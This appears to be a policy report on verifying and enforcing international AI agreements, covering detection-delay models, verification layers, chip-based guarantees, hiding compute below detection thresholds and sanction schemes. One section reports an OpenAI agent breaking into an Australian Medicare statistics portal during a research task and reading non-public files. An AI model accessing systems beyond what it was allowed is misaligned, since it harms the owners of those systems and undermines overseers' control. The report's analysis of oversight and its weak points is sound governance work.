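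A safety condition in a government contract would work only if the agency was prepared to cancel. Because it had no replacement ready, the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war even after calling its developer, Anthropic, a threat to national security. An agency without a replacement would find it just as hard to give up a model whose developer had skipped a safety test.

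## Whether breaches can be detected and answered in time

An agency can cancel a contract over a skipped safety test only if it finds out that the developer skipped it. A club that threatens to exclude a developer and a state that threatens to withhold chips also have to detect the breach first. If nobody can detect a breach, p in the compliance condition p × L ≥ G is zero, so the expected loss is zero no matter how large the penalty L is.

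### What a delay does to a penalty

The condition also treats the gain G as fixed, but a state that trains a forbidden model usually gains more the longer it carries on. Let g be the gain per month, t the number of months until the other parties find the breach and stop it, and r the chance that they punish it once they have found it. Complying is at least as good when

r × L ≥ g × t.

Suppose the penalty for a breach is L = 40, the violator gains g = 4 for each month the breach lasts, and punishment is certain. A three-month breach gains the violator 12 but brings a penalty of 40, which leaves it worse off. At ten months the gain equals the penalty, and at twelve the violator comes out 8 ahead. If punishment follows only half the time, the penalty stops deterring after five months. Progress in AI may also speed up further progress. If the gain is 4 in the first month, 8 in the second, 12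 in the third and so on, even a certain penalty of 40 stops deterring after four months.

A violator cannot know in advance when others will detect the breach. If their chance of detecting it is the same each month, a breach lasts on average one month divided by that chance. With g = 4 and r = 0.5, the monthly chance must be at least 20 percent.

A penalty that grows with the length of the breach would help. But if the penalty is a loss of access, a long breach also gives the violator time to improve its outside option, which makes the loss smaller.

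In a race between two powers, the worst effect of a delay may be that the violator wins. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, modelled this case. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 for each side. Let w be the value of winning the race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v the chance that the first side to cheat wins. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is then worth less than complying when

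w × (1 − c) × v < 1.

With w = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement holds only if v stays below about 0.74. Cheating is worth 0.81 if quick detection keeps v at 0.6, but 1.08 if slow detection lets v rise to 0.8, which is enough to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie thought monitoring could plausibly be quick enough, but the result depends heavily on w, which they note could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that values every additional resource equally. At w = 3, v would have to stay below 0.37. Two equal rivals start at v = 0.5, so even immediate detection would not deter them.

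### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One such rule might require developers to test, before releasing a frontier model widely, whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer trained the model as it says and that the test results came from that model. They would also have to rule out undeclared work in both known and unknown data centres.

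The paper describes six "layers" of verification. Each relies on different equipment or people, so one can fail without the others failing too.

| Layer | What it could show | Access needed | Readiness | What a state might expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip has been doing | Chips that both sides trust | Basic versions are common, but hard security problems remain | Records of its models and code |
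| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Installation in data centres | Needs further research, and new hardware for the strongest versions | Data from inside its training runs |
| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Installation in data centres, and a secure site for repeating some of the work | Unsolved technical problems | Code and data for the repeated work |
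| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach that staff know about | A safe way for staff to report | Ready | What staff reveal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a developer's account | Permission to question staff | Nearly ready | What staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | No permission | Already in use for other treaties | Whatever a rival can collect |

States could set up the whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. How well these work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to those responsible. The technical layers could give more exact answers, and Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data on small, jointly secured computers so that neither side sees the other's secrets. But they expect a determined state could get round these layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their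 working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices it describes.

### Access as a substitute for technology

A state that does not want to wait for new verification devices can let inspectors in instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compared methods for three tasks and found that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

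- **Locating AI chips.** Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start at once, but the host would have to open its sites to foreigners. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in known places. This would need no visits and reveal only a general location, but it requires chips with better protection against tampering.
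- **Checking that a known data centre is not running a large training project.** The operator could record what every chip does, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work at a site both sides trust. They would then check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. Building a site that both sides trust with their code would be difficult. A simpler method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to enter the building but not to see any code.
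- **Checking a safety test.** Both sides could run the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code they have both approved. This could show that the tested model is the one in use without revealing the model or the test questions. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but they may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A genuine result may also say little about how dangerous the model is, because the science of testing is still immature.

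Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that many agreements could be verified at short notice if governments granted enough access. McBride and Thierer expect rivals to refuse deep access to models, data and code, but counting chips and limiting data flows would not require access to code or models. A government might still refuse these measures, since inspectors would learn where its data centres are and how many chips they hold.

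### Guarantees attached to the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's work and compare it with what the owner declared, or block work that breaks agreed rules. If the processor is used only for verification, the owner knows exactly what it is proving to the other side and can refuse.

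Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Getting rivals to trust it would be harder, because each would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could examine an existing design together, develop a new one jointly, or each make a processor for a device that locks down if the two processors produce different results. In their example, using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

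Inspectors from each bloc would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a faulty batch of 1,000, so they would need other checks. A state could therefore keep its models private under a flexHEG agreement, but it would have to reveal a lot about how it makes chips.

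### The enforcement breaking point

These methods work best on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked which parts of an agreement fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They call the amount of computing at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

States will probably be able to keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones, because inspectors can follow each chip individually and only a few companies make them. Finding unknown facilities is harder, because a small data centre looks much like other buildings, uses an unremarkable amount of electricity and employs few people.

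Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that states could find most facilities with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. They could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. The 10,000 figure rests on one study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records help too. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unaccounted-for total to around a million.

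The lower the limit on training compute, the less time other states have to find a hidden facility before it breaks the limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days, which leaves other states almost no time to find them. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same facility would take almost eight years to reach.

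A strict limit on computing power depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because searching for them later is too slow. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, and a cluster just over that threshold is far too small for satellites to detect. Looser limits will face the same difficulty if better algorithms keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs.

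### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

Delays can be long even when the developer itself reports the incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

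Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government gave to parliament. By 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, OpenAI had recorded it internally during a review of its agents' past activity. It waited another four weeks before telling Australia, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

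Australia had not noticed the breach on its own. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The government was able to demand and get an explanation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach, and said publicly that he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Altman declined to appear at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon went instead, apologised, and promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately. He also said the company was reviewing its tests back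 to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. Australian pressure was probably only part of the reason for these measures, since OpenAI had begun looking for other incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Australia did not obtain a penalty. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

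On 10 November Albanese announced plans for such a law, which the government intends to introduce in 2027. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review but has not released the review's findings. The review recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting scheme with deadlines (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), which is weaker than what Albanese announced.

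A reporting deadline would shorten only the four weeks after OpenAI learned of the breach. To shorten the eight weeks before that, Australia would have to make developers monitor their agents while they run. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach might discourage it from looking for breaches. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office. A similar message could get lost between Washington and Beijing, and their planned incident channel has no reporting deadline either.

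Australia could put more pressure on OpenAI by restricting its business in the country. But the government also wants American AI companies to invest there, so the threat would not be very convincing after an incident the government had described as minor.

### Who judges a breach and who responds

OpenAI admitted what its agent had done, but a state accused of breaking an AI agreement will probably deny it, and the evidence may be ambiguous. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real breaches, using a method that catches 90 percent of breaches but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other cases. They would flag 45 real breaches and about 48 compliant cases, so slightly more than half of their alarms would be false.

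If the inspectors act only when a second, independent and equally accurate method agrees with the first, they will respond to about 40 real breaches and two false alarms. This is a good reason to combine several of the layers that Baker and colleagues describe. But a second check takes time, and it lets about five more real breaches go unpunished.

An agreement can make compliance easier to judge by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can already assume the worst when a state keeps them out. The parties still have to decide who makes the final judgment and who acts on it, which affects how quickly a violator faces any consequences.

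**Reciprocal withdrawal** is the fastest response, because the injured state can judge the evidence itself and stop complying without persuading anyone else or revealing how its spies learned of the breach. Aarne and Petrie think this makes an agreement that relies on verification alone fairly stable, since a cheat cannot get far ahead before its rival responds. However, a false alarm can end the agreement, and both sides would still have many unrestricted chips they could use to start a dangerous race. Withdrawal also does nothing for countries that have no advanced AI projects to resume.

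**Collective sanctions** can impose a heavier penalty and give weaker states a part in the response. But members must agree on the facts, and intelligence from one government is hard for the others to check. In the example with g = 4 and L = 40, suppose inspectors find a breach after five months, when the violator has gained 20. If the breach continues while members take another six months to agree on sanctions, the gain reaches 44, more than the penalty. An agreement could reduce this delay by specifying sanctions in advance and applying them unless members vote to stop them, much as World Trade Organization rulings take effect unless every member rejects them.

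With **automatic limits built into chips**, states would decide how to respond before any breach occurs. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, a flexHEG blocks work that breaks the current rules, and a small group of major states must all sign any change to them. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so everyone has to install the latest version. Chips without valid rules stop working or can do only small tasks. A majority of the group could extend the existing rules, so no single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

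Every major state has a veto, so new rules can be only as strict as the state least worried about the risks will accept. The veto protects the major states from one another but gives smaller states less protection, although Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could share one. The group might also be able to switch off a violator's chips by withholding an operating licence. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie would let a chip keep running if any major state signed its licence. But a major state could then presumably sign for its own chips, so this penalty would work only against countries that no major state would sign for.

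If the limits built into one side's AI chips failed, the other side's chips would still be restricted, and removing those restrictions might take time. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. They would prefer built-in limits if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. In 2025, they did not consider this particularly plausible. Most of the millions of AI chips already in data centres have no such limits, so governments would have to monitor or replace them before built-in limits could enforce an agreement automatically.
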